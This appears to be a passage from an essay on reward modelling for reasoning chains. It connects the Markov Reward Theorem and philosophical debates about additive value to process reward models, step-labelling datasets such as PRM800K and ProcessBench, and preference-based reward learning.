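The telescoping recipe needs only these four conditions. To get rewards that depend on the latest step alone, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two continuations A and B. The difference in value between them may stay the same or shrink, by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t, but it may not grow or change direction:

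u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if each step has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that, for any continuation w,

u(t·w) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(w).

A chain of three steps is then worth r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). Each reward depends only on its own step, but its weight depends on the steps before it. The total is a plain sum only if every discount is 1. In that case, if a coin toss decides between two continuations, adding an extra step in front of one has the same expected value as adding it in front of the other.

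The verdict "every step valid" passes this test. A correct step gets a reward of 0 and a discount of 1, and an error gets a reward of −1 and a discount of 0. The first error therefore subtracts 1, and its discount cancels all later rewards. The four chains are worth 0, −1, −1 and −1, and adding 1 to each gives the verdict. The same numbers work for a chain of any length, as long as each step is labelled right or wrong.

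The verdict "right answer" does not meet the theorem's condition. After a correct multiplication, the correct subtraction scores 1 more than the wrong one, but after a wrong multiplication it scores 1 less. One of the two multiplications would therefore need a negative discount, which the theorem does not allow. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure, from earlier work by David Abel and others. An agent passes through two states with the same two actions available in each, and the goal is to take different actions in the two states. Whichever action the agent takes first, the other is better in the second state. Abel and his co-authors later found that the problem goes away if the state includes more information.

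### Reward multipliers

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already derived a similar formula from a simpler condition, memorylessness. This condition requires that preferences between possible futures from the current state don't depend on how that state was reached. Under it, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier that applies to everything later, so the total need not be the usual sum of rewards.

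Unlike the discounts in the Markov Reward Theorem, these multipliers can be larger than 1, but they cannot be 0. The verdict "every step valid" therefore violates memorylessness if the state records only that the multiplication is finished, because the choice of subtraction matters only after a correct multiplication.

With multipliers, a chain of better steps can be worth less than a chain of worse ones. Suppose one opening step is worth 2 and multiplies the value of what follows by 0.1, while another is worth 1 and multiplies it by 3. The second step can be worth either 5 or 1. The better opening followed by the better second step gives 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5, while the worse opening followed by the worse second step gives 1 + 3 × 1 = 4.

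Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a plain sum needs a stronger condition, additivity, which fixes every multiplier at 1 and excludes cases like this one. They say the condition is hard to interpret directly and suggest looking at its consequences. Additivity implies that when part of a trajectory is fixed, one can optimise each open part separately and ignore the fixed part. Someone finishing a half-written proof could then choose the best ending from the state the proof has reached, without considering how it got there. A task that fails this check is not additive, but passing it does not prove that the task is additive.

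The verdict "right answer" could be written with a multiplier of −1. A correct subtraction would be worth +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, and a wrong multiplication would multiply the value of what follows by −1. The four chains then total +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, and adding 0.5 to each gives the verdict. But both theorems rule out this multiplier because it reverses the value of later steps.

The paper's last and strictest condition, path-obliviousness, applies to tasks where only the final state matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, freestyle swimming and tennis as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where the performance itself counts. When the condition holds, a trajectory is worth φ(end) − φ(start), where φ assigns a number to each state. The verdict "right answer" depends only on how a chain ends, as in a swimming race, whereas "every step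 valid" depends on the steps themselves, as in a gymnastics routine. The formula is the same telescoping sum with states in place of prefixes, so how restrictive it is depends on what a state contains.

### What counts as the state?

In reinforcement learning, a reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and the action taken there. For a language model, the state usually contains all the tokens so far, so a Markov reward can depend on the whole prefix. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state this way in *From r to Q*, and the next state is the same text with one more token added.

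This definition also makes path-obliviousness trivial. A model can reach a given prefix from the problem only by writing exactly that text, so there are never two routes to the same state that the trainer would have to treat alike. Because the final state contains the whole chain, even a verdict that depends on the route depends only on the final state, as a gymnastics score would if the final state included a recording of the routine.

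Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh propose putting more of the past into the state when a goal does not fit their conditions. Often a small part of the past is enough. If the state in the subtraction problem is the number reached so far, the verdict "right answer" is a sum of step rewards, with 1 for any subtraction that arrives at 150 and 0 for everything else. For "every step valid", the state also needs a mark that records whether an error has occurred yet. The step that changes the mark gets −1, all other steps get 0, and adding 1 to the total gives the verdict. But if the verdict is that a long argument never contradicts itself, the state has to keep every claim that a later line might contradict. The size of the smallest state that works is more informative about how far a verdict depends on context than the label "Markov".

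Requiring a reward to be Markovian would be more restrictive in a system like the one in *The Markovian Thinker* (2025). Under the usual definition, the state grows as the model writes, and so does the compute needed to process it. The paper proposes a policy that reads a state of constant size, however long the reasoning becomes. A reward calculated from that state could not reflect an early mistake that was no longer in it, although a trainer could still score the chain with a checker that reads all of it.

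### Can a step stand alone?

The Markov Reward Theorem compares continuations with and without an earlier step, so it assumes that a subtraction has some value when nothing comes before it.

Brown's claim that additivity matters only for things that can exist independently rests on two premises. One is that, among propositions, additivity puts almost no limit on the values of wholes. Brown starts with the values of the wholes and derives the parts' values from them. The smallest parts are propositions that each rule out one possibility. For the four chains, they are "it is not the flawless chain", "it is not the 140 chain", "it is not the 160 chain" and "it is not the chain with two errors". Whichever chain the model writes, three of these propositions are true. Under "right answer", Brown's method gives them the values −1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, in that order. The flawless chain makes the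 last three true, and their values add up to 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The 140 chain makes the first, third and fourth true, and their values add up to −1/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 0. The sums for the other two chains are also correct.

The other premise is that only the values of complete objects have practical importance. An object is complete if it can exist without being part of something larger. Being red is incomplete, since nothing is red without being some particular shade of red. "It is not the 140 chain" is also incomplete, because a model can make it true only by writing one of the other three chains, and the value of that chain is what matters. A quarter of a painting is complete, because a painter who likes only one corner could cut it out and hang it. The vocal line of a song is complete too, because a singer can perform it alone.

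For complete parts, additivity is a substantive claim, and Brown thinks it is often false. For example, a painting may be good because its two halves contrast, but neither half has that contrast by itself.

Brown's method derives the values of the parts from the values of the wholes, which might seem like cheating because the parts' values were supposed to explain the value of the whole. Brown answers that the paper is about whether the numbers agree, and that the explanatory claim is a different and less plausible one. Trainers cannot set that claim aside as easily, because judging a long chain by scoring its steps requires the step scores before the verdict, and Brown's method produces them after it.

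Reasoning steps seem to be a mixed case, because only some of them make a definite claim on their own. "170 − 30 = 140" does, but "Subtracting 30 from this gives 140" is true or false only once "this" refers to a number. A lemma with its own proof is like the singer's part, since another argument could use it unchanged, while a line that says only "the other case is similar" has little content without the case it refers to. Additivity is therefore close to an empty claim about steps that depend on others for their meaning. It is a real claim about steps that can stand alone, but the painting is a reason to doubt it.

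Perhaps the chain only needs to be divided differently. Brown discusses a proposal by the philosopher Graham Oddie, who counts value as additive if there is some set of independent features whose values add up. On Kant's view, happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. The values of virtue and happiness therefore do not add up, but they can if happiness is replaced with getting what one deserves. "Right answer" can be treated the same way, by replacing the correctness of the subtraction with whether the two steps match, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. A match is worth 1, a mismatch is worth 0, and the multiplication by itself is worth nothing.

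No such redescription works for "every step valid". It ranks one chain above three tied ones, and Oddie showed that no pair of independent features can produce that pattern. This verdict therefore fails Oddie's test but passes the one in the Markov Reward Theorem, while the verdict based on a match does the reverse. Brown considers Oddie's requirement arbitrary. For example, no set of independent features could describe exactly five possibilities, simply because five is prime. The requirement also gives a trainer little help, because rewarding a match requires looking at both steps.

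### Organicism and conditionalism as ways of scoring steps

Research on process reward models does not appear to mention organicism or conditionalism by name, so any correspondence between the philosophy and the engineering is a matter of interpretation. If each correct step gets a fixed score of +0.5 and each wrong step gets −0.5, the totals are right for the first three chains, but the chain with two errors gets −1.

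An organicist keeps the step scores and adds a term for the whole chain, while a conditionalist changes a step's score so that the sum matches the verdict. In the table, the conditionalist changes only the score of the subtraction step. Where the numbers differ between the two verdicts, the first number is for "right answer" and the number in brackets is for "every step valid".

| Chain | Sum of fixed scores | Organicist's term for the whole | Conditionalist's score for the subtraction |
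|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| wrong, right | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| right, wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| wrong, wrong | −1 | +2 (+1) | +1.5 (+0.5) |

The totals agree, as we would expect from Hurka's argument about organic unities. The organicist's term depends on which fixed scores are chosen. If a correct step scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, "right answer" would need a term of −1 for each of the first three chains and +1 for the last. No fixed scores make the term 0 for all four chains, so an organicist needs an independent reason to prefer one set of scores to another. Moore's isolation test was supposed to provide that reason, but it is useful here only if people can score a step in isolation.

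The conditionalist has to explain why a second mistake should be worth +1.5, three times as much as a correct subtraction. The conditionalist could equally well add the extra 2 points to the wrong multiplication, and Carlson objected that such choices are arbitrary. A reward model that reads only the prefix must put the adjustment on the subtraction, because it scores the multiplication before the subtraction exists. This is due to the order in which the steps are written, and is no reason to think that the subtraction is the part whose value changed. A reward model that read the finished chain could put the points on either step.

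The choice also affects how people could divide the checking. With fixed scores, different reviewers could each mark one step, but someone would then have to judge how the steps fit together. Conditional scores remove that separate judgement, but every reviewer has to read the context of the step they are marking.

Both philosophical positions suit the verdict "every step valid" better than "right answer". Someone who cares only about reaching 150 treats the steps as means, like the train ride to the gallery, and a prefix value measures how useful a step is for getting there. If sound working is part of what the judge values, the steps are parts in Moore's sense, and it makes sense to ask whether they keep their value in every chain. The conditionalist's numbers are also easier to accept under "every step valid". After a wrong multiplication, either subtraction scores +0.5, because the chain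 has already failed and the choice can't change that.

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) propose a reward model that closely follows the conditionalist pattern. They object that most PRMs classify each step separately, and that the rest do not properly connect step scores to the outcome. Their model estimates e(t), the probability that the chain goes wrong at step t given that it has not gone wrong before, and gives the step a reward of log(1 − e(t)). If three steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of being right, given that all earlier steps were right, their rewards are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69. These add up to −1.02, the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, which is the estimated probability that the chain reaches the correct answer.

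Zhang and colleagues compared this conditional model with four other kinds of reward model trained on the same data. In one test, each reward model picked one of 32 solutions that a small Qwen model had written for each problem from the MATH500 benchmark. The conditional model picked a correct solution 56.6% of the time, and the best alternative did so 55.2% of the time. With only eight solutions to choose from, an ordinary PRM beat the conditional model by 54.2% to 53.0%. When the reward models guided a search during generation, the conditional model had a larger lead over the best alternative, 63.0% to 58.8% with the largest number of samples.

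The formula never gives a step a positive reward, because a probability cannot exceed 1. A step that repairs an earlier mistake can at best avoid a further penalty. Zhang and colleagues define a wrong state as one from which the chain can no longer reach the correct answer. After 12 × 15 = 170, the model can still reach 150 by making a second mistake, so on a strict reading the chain has not yet gone wrong. Oddly, it goes wrong at the next line, when the model correctly subtracts 30 and gets 140. The trained model may score these steps differently, because it learned from step labels in an existing dataset, Math-Shepherd, and not from the definition alone.

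## Can a reasoning step be judged on its own?

People who label reasoning steps rarely judge them on their own. For the best-known datasets, they read each step after the problem and the earlier steps, so their labels already depend on this prefix. Some newer labelling methods also use what the model wrote afterwards. This later text may only reveal an error that was already there, as when the model points out its own mistake, or it may change what the step contributes to the chain. Only the second case would support conditionalism.

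### How people labelled PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues asked their labelers to rate each step as positive, negative or neutral. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. All other steps are negative. The paper's main text describes "neutral" a little differently, as a rating for ambiguous steps, such as a misleading line or a poor suggestion that is technically valid.

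These ratings measure more than whether a step is true. The line "12 × 15 = 180" makes progress the first time a model writes it. If the model repeats it two lines later, the line is still true, but under the instructions it should only be rated neutral.

Labelers saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution. The researchers thought a worked solution might bias labelers towards one method, while the answer could help them clear up their own misunderstandings. Before the main phase, each labeler rated 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time.

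In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, labelers rated several possible next steps at each point. The solution continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions ended up in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made little progress. In the main phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers stopped at the first negative step.

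The main phase focused on solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, because that model must have misjudged at least one of their steps. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase reached the right answer, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, so most of the labelled steps in the failed solutions were sound.

The reward model learned to predict each step's rating from the prefix up to and including that step. One of its mistakes shows why the prefix matters. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly counted 30 possible pairs of moves. It then counted five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, which gives a probability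 of 1/6. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she gave him, so there are ten ways and the probability is 1/3. The reward model missed the error. A person who saw only the line about five colours would probably have missed it too, because the line does not mention how many balls Bob has.

### Process supervision against outcome supervision

In the main 2023 experiment, the generator and both reward models were versions of GPT-4. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common answer. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions.

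These results changed little with the treatment of neutral steps, which are acceptable but make no progress. The process model reached 78.2% when neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% when they counted as bad.

The smaller experiment is more informative about what step labels add. Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of supervision:

- a check of the final answer
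- a single verdict on the whole solution from the large process model, which passed a solution only if it judged every step correct
- labels from the large process model for each step up to the first error

Reward models trained on whether every step was valid did better than those trained on whether the final answer was right, even though the researchers tested them all by whether they picked right answers. Lightman and colleagues explain that the large process model, which scores each step, can reject solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

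Step labels did even better. They came from the same judge as the verdict "every step valid", so they added only the location of the first error, which Lightman and colleagues think makes credit assignment easier. Their result is good evidence that a reward model learns more when its labels show where a chain fails, but it isn't evidence that steps have fixed values that add up, because the judge labeled each step with the earlier steps as input.

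### Right answers with faulty working

An earlier study found a much smaller advantage for process supervision, at least in final-answer accuracy. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one incorrect step.

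| Training of the policy | How the researchers chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on right answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on right answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
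| Imitation of human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two policies got the right answer almost equally often, but the one trained only on answers made far more errors in its working. The figures for trace error are rough because the two raters often disagreed. For the first policy, both raters found an error in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. The 19.8% in the table is the average of the two raters' results.

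Lightman and colleagues believe their results are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. In Lightman and colleagues' own data, a small amount of process supervision and a large amount of outcome supervision gave similar results, and process supervision did better only with more labels.

The outcome reward model in the earlier study was trained only on whether each final answer was right, but its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the correctness of the answers. This is possibly because a false step on an easy problem usually leads to a wrong answer, so detecting false steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

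On harder problems, correct answers more often come with errors in the working. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions by 12 open-source models and asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first error, if any, in each. Among solutions with the right answer, the share that contained an error was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The last two are sets of mostly Olympiad-level problems. Newer models may have lower rates. These shares do not show how often two errors cancel out, because they also include errors that the answer never depended on.

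The annotators found the work hard. They often hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution, and a fourth and fifth were added if needed to get three who agreed. About 30% of solutions never reached agreement and were left out of the dataset. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones.

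Someone also had to decide where each step began before anyone could label the steps. Some models put a blank line after every short remark, while others wrote several inferences in one paragraph, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide the solutions into more even steps. A correct inference followed by a false one gets a single label if both are in one paragraph, but counts as one correct step and one error if they are in separate paragraphs. The number of good steps in a chain therefore depends partly on the formatting.

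### What happens after the first error

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that is incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mistake got the label "correct", and the mistake and every step after it got "incorrect". Each label therefore records whether all the steps so far are correct. The label on the last step is almost the same as a verdict on whether every step is valid, except that a true step leading to a dead end also counts as a mistake.

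Zheng and colleagues gave no labels after the first error. They point out that if a step wrongly concludes that x is 2 instead of 3, the next lines may follow the rules of algebra and still be on the wrong path. Recent work still uses this test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a model that scores the validity of each prefix and places the error at the first step whose score falls below 0.5. It did better on ProcessBench than an ordinary process reward model trained in the same setup, but a model trained on many more step annotations had the best overall result.

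Stopping at the first error is a problem when models correct themselves. Suppose a model writes "12 × 15 = 170", then "170 − 30 = 140", and then "12 × 15 is really 180, so the answer is 150". The last step is correct and fixes the earlier mistake. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) proposed two rules for such cases. A step that builds on an earlier mistake without correcting it counts as incorrect ("error propagation"). A step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach counts as correct ("error cessation").

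| Labelling scheme | "12 × 15 = 170" | "170 − 30 = 140" | "12 × 15 is really 180, so the answer is 150" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, main phase | negative | no label | no label |
| Uesato and colleagues | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Zheng and colleagues | first error | no label | no label |
| Yang and colleagues | incorrect | incorrect | correct |

Unlike the convention in the earlier example, which counted "170 − 30 = 140" as right, all of these schemes make the value of that line depend on the steps before it.

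### Mistakes that the model repairs

Yang and colleagues tested three existing process reward models on two sets of solutions that all had right answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model that wrote the solutions had made mistakes and corrected them.

| Reward model | Accuracy, every step correct | Accuracy, mistakes repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
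| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

The test counts every solution in both sets as correct. A reward model that accepts only chains without errors would reject a repaired chain, and the test would mark that rejection as wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects this difference in standards as well as the model's mistakes.

Neither verdict used so far distinguishes a repaired chain from one in which two errors cancel out. Both chains pass under "right answer" and fail under "every step valid". A teacher would probably accept the repaired chain and reject the other, reasoning that a sound chain can contain errors as long as they are all corrected.

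This verdict can be written as a sum that starts at 1, subtracts 1 when an error enters a sound chain, and adds 1 when a step removes the error. The flawless chain gets 1, and the repaired chain gets 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 1. The chain with two cancelling errors gets 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because "170 − 30 = 150" reaches the right number without correcting anything.

In this sum, the step "12 × 15 is 180" is worth +1 after an uncorrected error and 0 in a flawless chain. This favours scoring steps by context, which a judge can do from the prefix alone. The judge doesn't have to go back and raise the score of the original mistake, as a conditionalist might do with early hardship that leads to something better. An organicist can reach the same totals by giving the correction no special value and adding 1 to the whole chain because it was repaired. The mistake then remains just as bad, which fits the thought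 that it would have been better not to make it.

Yang and colleagues trained a reward model on 1.7 million samples labelled by a language model under the two rules. When people checked labels by different models, they accepted 96.3% of those from OpenAI's o1 but only 66.8% of those from GPT-4o. The new reward model selected one of 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500 and was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best existing reward model. It used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution, so a mistake corrected before then would not necessarily lower the score.

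A further experiment casts doubt on how much the labels after the first error contributed. The researchers trained one model with all the labels and another with labels only up to the first error, but gave the second model extra solutions so that both had the same number of labels. On MATH500, both scored 79.2% with 64 candidates, and the second model was slightly ahead with 16 or 32. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the model with all the labels scored 23.3% and the other 16.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. Labeling later steps makes better use of each solution, but the evidence that those labels teach a model something special about repairs is weak.

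### Later steps as evidence

When a model corrects itself, the correction can help a judge find the original mistake. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses this idea to label steps. A language model receives the problem, the earlier steps, the current step and the rest of the chain. It is instructed to mark the current step as incorrect if later text corrects a flaw in it, even if the chain reaches the right answer. Corrections of unrelated mistakes do not count.

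*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) uses hindsight to judge a longer stretch of steps. The labelling model uses the locations of a critical mistake and of the later step where it is identified to classify the steps in between. It labels steps that check the mistake or its consequences as reflection, and steps that contain errors or continue from the mistake without correcting it as incorrect.

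Both methods let later text affect the label, but this does not mean that a later step changes the value of an earlier one. The step "12 × 15 = 170" was wrong when the model wrote it, and a grader could have marked it wrong immediately by checking the multiplication. The later correction only makes the error easier to find.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, built later steps into the reward model itself. To the usual forward reading, their design adds a second one in which the steps appear in reverse order, so that each step also gets a score based on the problem and the steps after it. A small network then chooses a weight g between 0 and 1 for each step:

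combined score = g × forward score + (1 − g) × backward score.

The researchers trained these models on Math-Shepherd's labels, which come from sampling continuations, and compared them with forward-only models in 54 set-ups. The combined models picked right answers more often in all 54. For the reward models based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average rose from 47.4% to 51.3%.

Reading a chain twice takes twice as much computation, so Zhang and colleagues also tested pairs of models that read in the same direction. The table gives averages over 12 of the set-ups, all with the Qwen model.

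| Reward model | Right answers picked |
|---|---|
| One forward reading | 46.9% |
| One backward reading | 46.3% |
| Two forward models, averaged | 47.7% |
| Two backward models, averaged | 47.7% |
| Forward and backward, averaged | 49.8% |
| Forward and backward, with learned weights | 50.9% |

The pairs that read in opposite directions did better than the pairs that read in the same direction, so extra computation does not explain the whole gain. The combined model was also better at finding the first error in ProcessBench, with an average F1 score of 30.2 compared with 24.6 for the forward model. F1 here balances accuracy on faulty solutions against accuracy on faultless ones, and its maximum is 100, so both models still made many mistakes.

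Zhang and colleagues argue that some steps cannot be judged without reading on. Their main example is a sequence that starts at 1, where each later term is twice the previous one plus 1. A solution correctly calculates the next terms as 3, 7 and 15, then proposes the formula 2n − 1 and gives a false proof of it. The formula scored 1.00 on the forward reading and 0.29 on the backward reading. The combined score was 0.31, so the network put nearly all the weight on the backward reading.

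But the example does not support the argument very well. The formula gives 5 for the third term, but the solution had already calculated that term as 7, so the error was detectable from the prefix. The forward model failed to detect it, and the later steps gave the combined model another chance to do so.

Another example shows what a backward reading misses. The problem asks for the radius of a circle whose area divided by its circumference is 20. A solution correctly writes πr²/(2πr) = 20, then drops the 2 and writes r²/r = 20, which gives a radius of 20 instead of 40. Everything after the error follows from it, and the faulty line scored 0.63 in the backward reading. It scored 0.01 in the forward reading, because it does not follow from the line before. The combined score was 0.18. One of the labels that Zhang and colleagues print with this example wrongly marks the correct equation πr²/(2πr)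 = 20 as false, although all three reward models gave that equation a score of 1.00.

The backward reading may also work partly because it shows the model the answer early. The final step comes first in reverse order, so the model has read the answer before it scores any other step. Zhang and colleagues say that in the sequence example, the model caught the false conclusion when reading backward by comparing it directly with the problem. This is closer to judging the outcome than to judging the steps, and it could improve the choice of solutions without showing that a step's value depends on what follows it.

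### Correct steps that lead nowhere

A step's usefulness depends on later steps. Suppose a model working on 12 × 15 − 30 first writes "12 × 30 = 360". This line helps if the model then halves the result to get 180, but it is a detour if the model drops the idea and multiplies 12 by 15 directly. The line and everything before it are identical in both chains, so a judge who reads no further can't tell whether the line was useful.

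He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, had people label correctness and usefulness separately. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 long chains from three reasoning models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The researchers divided each chain into sections that each cover one subtask, averaging about 16 per chain. A section counts as useful if it can help lead to the right answer. By this standard, 27% of the sections were redundant.

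About 68% of the models' attempts to reflect on and correct their work also failed to lead to the right answer. The researchers had selected chains that were likely to contain errors, so the failure rate may be lower in ordinary chains.

Yang and colleagues print a solution containing a reflection that fails to correct the model's error. In the problem, chord AB cuts off an arc of 120 degrees, and point C lies on that arc. The model gives angle ACB as 60 degrees, writes "Wait, no", and then settles on 60 degrees again. The correct angle is 120 degrees, because C lies on the 120-degree arc and the angle is therefore half of the remaining 240 degrees. A labeler who gave credit for any check would reward this passage.

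The dependence on later steps does not support conditionalism, because usefulness is the value of a means, like the train ride to the gallery, and Moore never claimed that this kind of value stays fixed. Someone who values the working for its own sake can say that "12 × 30 = 360" is equally sound arithmetic in both chains. To support conditionalism, a later step would have to change how good the line is as reasoning, and none of these label sets shows that happening.

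The purpose of a score also matters. In reinforcement learning, a trainer may want to reward useful steps more than ones that contribute nothing, and has the finished chain when assigning rewards. A search that scores steps while the model is still writing can only estimate whether they will be useful.

### Judges that read the whole chain

A language model can also act as a critic, reading a finished chain and reporting its faults directly. Zheng and colleagues found that critics did better on ProcessBench than the process reward models available in 2024, which often failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

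He et al. compared critics with process reward models on longer chains. Each critic read a whole chain and listed all the sections with errors. For the process reward models, the researchers flagged any section whose score was more than one standard deviation below the average. F1 combines the share of faulty sections that were flagged with the share of flagged sections that were faulty.

| Judge | Faulty sections found | Flagged sections that were faulty | F1 |
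|---|---|---|---|
| Best critic, GPT-4-turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 |
| Best process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2 |

The best critic found far more of the errors, though more than half of the errors it reported were false. Only six of the 17 critics tested had a higher F1 than the best process reward model, and the other 11 had a lower one. The critics and reward models also differed in size and training, so we can't tell from these results how much reading the whole chain helps. All of these models are now old, and current ones may do much better.

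Critic models became less accurate as the chains grew longer. Process reward models were steadier, which He and colleagues attribute to their scoring one section at a time. A judge that reads the whole chain can in principle compare distant steps, but it may overlook a small error among thousands of words. Models were also worse at finding errors in their own chains than in other models' chains, with a difference of 36% for DeepSeek-R1.

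A context-dependent score for a single step can capture an omission, without a judgement of the whole chain, as long as that step relies on the missing part. Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions and missing justifications as errors. Suppose a model has to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It shows this for even n and concludes that it always holds. The conclusion is true and every line before it is correct, but the proof never considers odd n. An annotator can mark the conclusion as the faulty step because it does not follow from the steps before it.

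Inconsistencies are harder to assign to one step. A solution might use x for the number of apples in one line and for the number of boxes in another. Either use would be fine on its own. An annotator looking for the first error has to blame the later line, but changing the earlier one would repair the solution just as well. The fault seems to lie in the combination of the two lines, as an organicist would say.

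The long runs of neutral steps in the early phase of PRM800K are the clearest case for a separate reward term. Each step was correct and reasonable, and a labeler had no reason to reject the tenth after accepting the ninth. The solution was poor because so many steps achieved so little. A trainer could make each extra step worth slightly less than the one before, but would then be judging the progress of the whole chain and spreading the result over its steps. A single deduction for lack of progress would serve the same purpose and make that judgment explicit.

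Bad plans may be a similar problem. In DeltaBench, judges were generally best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 for calculation and 23 for strategy. A wrong calculation is usually visible in one line, but a poor strategy can consist entirely of correct lines, so a judge may have to read many of them together to see the problem.

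## Can step rewards be recovered from judgements of whole chains?

Judgements of whole chains do not determine step rewards by themselves. In a two-step chain, a total of 1 could come from rewards of 0 and 1, of ½ and ½, or of −3 and 4. A method that calculates step rewards from these judgements therefore has to assume how the judgements depend on the steps, and most methods assume they depend on the sum of the step rewards. Developers use such methods because checking a final answer, or asking someone which of two chains is better, takes much less work than labelling every step.

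### Learning from comparisons

The usual way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each option a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If chains A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

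Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this formula to behaviour that unfolds in steps. People watched pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games and chose the better clip. The researchers wrote the score of each clip as a sum of step rewards,

R(A) = r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(aₜ),

and trained a neural network to find the rewards that made the choices most probable. Nobody ever scored a single step.

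The sum was a modelling decision, since the Bradley–Terry formula needs only one score for each chain. Most reward models for chatbots now work without a sum. Nikulkov (2026) explains in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that these models read a whole response and give its score at the last token, and that training uses only that score, not the outputs at earlier tokens.

Fitting a sum of step rewards does not test whether a chain's value is such a sum, because the procedure returns the best available rewards even when none fit well. Suppose judges comparing chains for the problem 12 × 15 − 30 care only about whether every step is valid. They prefer the flawless chain to any faulty one 90% of the time and choose at random between faulty ones. If every pair of chains comes up equally often, the best-fitting context-free rewards make a right step worth about 0.93 more than a wrong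 one.

| Comparison | Judges prefer the first | Fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| No errors against one error | 90% | 72% |
| No errors against two errors | 90% | 87% |
| One error against two errors | 50% | 72% |

The fitted rewards imply that judges clearly prefer one error to two, but the judges have no such preference. A researcher would discover this only by comparing the predicted choices with the actual ones. If each step's reward could depend on the steps before it, the mismatch would disappear, but a good fit would then not be evidence for additivity, since such rewards can reproduce any set of scores.

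### Do people judge reward or regret?

Knox and colleagues proposed a different account of what people compare in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022). On their account, people judge how far each step falls short of the best step available at that point. Let V*(h) be the verdict that an ideal policy could expect from prefix h, and let V* of a finished chain be its verdict. When the only reward is the verdict at the end, the regret of step t is

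regret(t; h) = V*(h) − V*(h·t).

The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that each score is now minus the total regret.

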